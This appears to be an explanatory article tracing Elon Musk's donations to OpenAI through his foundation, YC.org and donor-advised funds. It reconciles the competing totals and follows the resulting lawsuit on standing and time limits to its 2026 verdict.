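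The grant list doesn't show connections like these, so the newspaper had to combine it with other information. The Daily Caller News Foundation, retelling the article, reports that the Musk Foundation gave $183,000 in 2010 to help launch Kitchen Community, a charity that paid Kimbal Musk almost $85,000 between 2010 and 2016. Only the $183,000 grant belongs on the Musk Foundation's return. The Musk Foundation also funded solar panels for people affected by the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima earthquake. SolarCity, which Musk's cousin ran and which later merged with Tesla, took part in both projects.

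The Guardian found the AI money in a similar way. It connected Altman's positions at YC.org and OpenAI with the foundation's $10 million grant to YC.org, and noted that the grant made up most of YC.org's revenue. YC.org took in about $16.6 million in 2016, so the foundation's share was roughly 60%.

### TechCrunch and the $100 million

Musk's own statements prompted the second investigation. On 15 March 2023 he complained on Twitter that a nonprofit "to which I donated ~$100M" had become a $30 billion for-profit company (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming '$30B market cap for-profit'*). He repeated the $100 million figure a week later, but on 16 May he told CNBC that he wasn't sure of the exact number and that it was "on the order of $50 million".

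TechCrunch published its findings the next day, using documents filed with the IRS and a state regulator. According to The Tribune's *Musk never donated $100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI*, a news agency's account of the article, TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million "definitively" to Musk. Of this, $10 million was the foundation's grant to YC.org. The rest came from the $16 million that YC.org gave OpenAI in 2017, but TechCrunch thought only that at least $5 million of that was "likely" his, so "definitively" is too strong for a third of the total. The foundation made only one grant to YC.org in tax year 2016, so another $5 million before July 2017 would have had to come from one of Musk's donor-advised funds or from Musk himself.

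TechCrunch also concluded that Musk could not have given $100 million. An upper limit like this can be found by subtracting the gifts of other known donors from the total contributions OpenAI reported and treating the remainder as Musk's. OpenAI reported $130.5 million in contributions for 2016 to 2019, so finding a little over $30.5 million from other donors is enough to rule out $100 million from Musk.

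The remainder is a poor estimate of what Musk gave, since it includes the money of every unidentified donor. It is also too low as a ceiling if Musk paid for something that OpenAI never recorded as a contribution, such as rent sent straight to a landlord. The same is true if another donor announced a gift but never paid it, because the calculation would subtract money that OpenAI never received.

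Checking the dates is simpler and doesn't require identifying other donors. OpenAI reported $47.0 million in contributions from all donors in 2016 and 2017. To reach $100 million, Musk would have had to give at least $53 million after 2017, and he left the board in February 2018. Even to reach $50 million, he would have had to be OpenAI's only donor through 2017 and give another $3 million later. This check could also miss unrecorded gifts, but they would have had to be very large to bring his total to $100 million.

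### What got lost in retelling

Later accounts often left out the intermediary. One popular online encyclopedia says the foundation gave $25 million "directly" to nonprofits from 2002 to 2018, including $10 million to OpenAI. The encyclopedia uses "directly" to distinguish these grants from transfers to donor-advised funds, but readers will naturally conclude that the foundation's return lists a grant to OpenAI, which it doesn't.

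The Daily Caller News Foundation's version also wrongly describes OpenAI as a foundation that Musk created "to regulate artificial intelligence" and says that the IRS's review prohibited it from accepting any initial funds. OpenAI was a research laboratory, and it could accept money while the IRS considered its application. The article attributes the $54 million total for the Musk Foundation's giving to an "IRS analysis", but The Guardian calculated the total from returns that the foundation had filed with the IRS.

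The Tribune accurately reported in its headline that "only $15 mn can be traced", but it's easy to misremember that figure as the total Musk gave. The lawsuit later established that he gave more than twice as much.

### The competing totals

Musk first sued OpenAI in California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a new one in federal court in August. In a blog post responding to the first suit, OpenAI (2024) said it had raised "less than $45M from Elon and more than $90M from other donors". Musk's lawyer put Musk's contributions at about $45 million, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg Government reported that Musk gave a lower figure on the witness stand, testifying, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million."

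| Date | Who gave the figure | Total | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2023 | Musk | about $100 million | Twitter post |
| 16 May 2023 | Musk | about $50 million | television interview |
| 17 May 2023 | TechCrunch | about $15 million traceable | public filings |
| 5 March 2024 | OpenAI | less than $45 million | blog post during a lawsuit |
| by March 2025 | Musk's lawyer | about $45 million | lawyer's statement |
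| 15 January 2026 | the judge | about $38 million | undisputed facts in the court record |
| 29 April 2026 | Musk | $38 million | sworn testimony |

The $38 million figure is by far the best supported. Both sides accepted it, although Musk had a reason to want a higher number and OpenAI a lower one. It also fits OpenAI's accounts. In its motion for summary judgment (a request to decide the case without a trial), OpenAI (2025) cited its tax filings for total contributions of $133.2 million from 2016 to 2020. Subtracting $38 million leaves $95.2 million from other donors, consistent with the "more than $90M" in the blog post.

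Notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in early November 2017 support the same conclusion. In the notes, which OpenAI reproduced in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk complains that he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions". Seventy percent of everything OpenAI received by the end of 2017 is about $33 million, so he can't have given $50 million in cash by then, let alone $100 million, unless much of it went unrecorded.

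Musk partly stood by the higher figure, testifying that his money, reputation and other intangible contributions together were worth more than $100 million, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with his 2023 posts. In one, he said he had "donated the first $100 million", which most people would read as a sum of money.

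### The parts of the $38 million

FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* lists two components of the total, $12.7 million in office rent and quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017. Subtracting the rent from the total leaves about $25.3 million, or roughly five quarterly payments. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, testified at the trial, and Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight* describes the payments as lasting about a year, which is consistent with five payments. Eight payments, one for each quarter of 2016 and 2017, would have totaled $40 million before rent.

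| Part | Approximate amount | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's grant to YC.org | $10 million | through YC.org |
| Other quarterly payments | $15 million | through donor-advised funds, possibly in part through YC.org |
| Office rent | $12.7 million | probably through donor-advised funds |

The route of the rent money is the least certain. Musk could have paid the landlord himself, but OpenAI's motion calls the rent "monthly indirect contributions", and the judge wrote that the whole $38 million or so went through YC.org and the funds. If the judge is right, the foundation's transfers to Fidelity Charitable could have covered some of the rent, though no public document connects the two.

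Just under $10 million of the rent, about a quarter of Musk's total support, came after he left the board. He testified that he stopped giving in 2020 because he no longer trusted Altman. OpenAI had just given Microsoft an exclusive license to GPT-3, its language model at the time.

TechCrunch's $15 million figure was low mainly because public filings don't list the other payments under Musk's name. Adding the rent brings the total to $27.7 million, and two more quarterly payments would account for nearly all of the remaining $10.3 million.

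### Tax filings in the court papers

The foundation's Form 990-PF seems to have played no part in the case. The judge's order doesn't mention the foundation, and the public text of OpenAI's motion doesn't cite the form, though redactions cover much of the factual background. *Elon Musk seeking up to $134 billion from OpenAI, Microsoft* (Burke, 2026) reports that Musk's expert witness, the financial economist C. Paul Wazzan, started from the same $38 million, but it gives no source for his figure. Wazzan also counted Musk's expertise and industry contacts, and calculated that Musk was entitled to between $65.5 billion and $109.43 billion from OpenAI, plus up to $25.06 billion from Microsoft.

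A sealed exhibit could still include the returns. OpenAI's motion comes closest to mentioning them in a footnote, which explains that private foundations "like the Musk Foundation" must make a minimum amount of qualifying distributions each year. The rest of the footnote is redacted. OpenAI was arguing at that point that Musk had received tax benefits in exchange for giving up control of the money, so the redacted text may say that the transfers counted toward that minimum.

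The parties had little need for the public returns because they had Birchall's testimony, Musk's agreements with the fund sponsors, and records of the payments, which could show what happened after the money left the foundation.

Other tax documents were more useful to the defense. OpenAI pointed out that its own returns and audited accounts reported no donations with special restrictions, and that Musk had access to them and never objected. Microsoft, a co-defendant, noted that OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with Musk. YC.org's return would have helped a little, since it lists the purpose of the $10 million as "General Support", but charities use that phrase routinely, so it is weak evidence of what Musk and OpenAI had agreed.

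OpenAI could also have used the foundation's return to argue that Musk wasn't the first donor of the $10 million for YC.org. The return lists that money as a grant from the foundation, which is legally separate from Musk and was not a plaintiff. This argument doesn't appear in the motion's public text, and the judge treated all of the $38 million as Musk's.

### Did the intermediaries cost Musk his right to sue?

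OpenAI did argue more broadly that the route the money took left Musk without standing, the personal legal stake a plaintiff needs to sue in federal court. It said he had not given it the cash himself. He had given the money to Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org, which then owned and controlled it and made the donations. Musk had accepted an immediate tax deduction on those terms, and he conceded that he had kept no right to get the money back.

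OpenAI cited *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Philip Pinkert had a donor-advised fund and sued its sponsor over excessive fees, but the court held that he lacked standing. OpenAI argued that Musk's position was even weaker, because he was suing a charity that had received money from such a fund rather than the fund's sponsor. It said no court had ever let a donor to such a fund sue over how the eventual recipient used the money.

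Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument on 15 January 2026, writing that Musk was "not stripped of standing" by his choice to give through other organizations. She considered *Pinkert* different because Pinkert had never reserved a right to advise the sponsor about fees, whereas Musk had a right to advise the funds on grants and had used it to send money to OpenAI. Musk was also suing the recipient for breaking the alleged terms of a gift, a situation the lower court in *Pinkert* had distinguished from the case before it. Nobody had identified a time when YC.org or a fund failed to pass on the money as Musk directed.

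She was also concerned that if giving through an intermediary ended a donor's right to sue, a large share of charitable trusts would become harder to enforce. State attorneys general could still act, but California's had turned down Musk's request to sue on the state's behalf.

OpenAI had the stronger argument about ownership, as the judge largely conceded. Her answer depends on treating the right to advise a donor-advised fund as valuable in itself, even though the fund's sponsor may legally ignore the advice. That is realistic, since sponsors that often refused would soon lose their donors. But it fits poorly with the tax rules, which give the donor a deduction precisely because the money is no longer his.

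The parties also disputed whether the gifts created a trust at all. OpenAI argued that Musk had given to support its general purposes, and that such a gift has no terms a donor can enforce. Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and remain open source. Gonzalez Rogers thought such conditions could be enough to create a trust even though they matched OpenAI's stated mission, and left the question of whether Musk had set them for trial. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026), Musk acknowledged at trial that he had no contract covering his donations, but said, "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit."

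### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about time limits on the verdict form, so they made no finding on whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk.

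The history of Musk's donations could have mattered a good deal on only one issue, whether he sued in time. He had two years to bring the unjust enrichment claim, and he filed the federal case in August 2024. OpenAI argued that the two years began no later than his last payment, on 14 September 2020. Musk replied that he had no reason to suspect wrongdoing until 2023, when Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment. OpenAI countered that he had already felt "swindled" in 2017 and had received a document with the terms of its planned for-profit company in 2018. Musk testified that he had read only the document's bold headline.

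Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. His lawyer Steven Molo told the Daily Journal that the evidence on the charitable trust claim was "quite strong in our favor". Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because the date Musk should have known is a question of fact. OpenAI has since written that "the court has affirmed" the verdict, which most likely refers to Gonzalez Rogers accepting it, not to a decision on appeal.

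Her ruling on intermediaries stands, but it doesn't bind other judges. If the Ninth Circuit hears the case, OpenAI can raise the point again, because a plaintiff in federal court must have standing at every stage.
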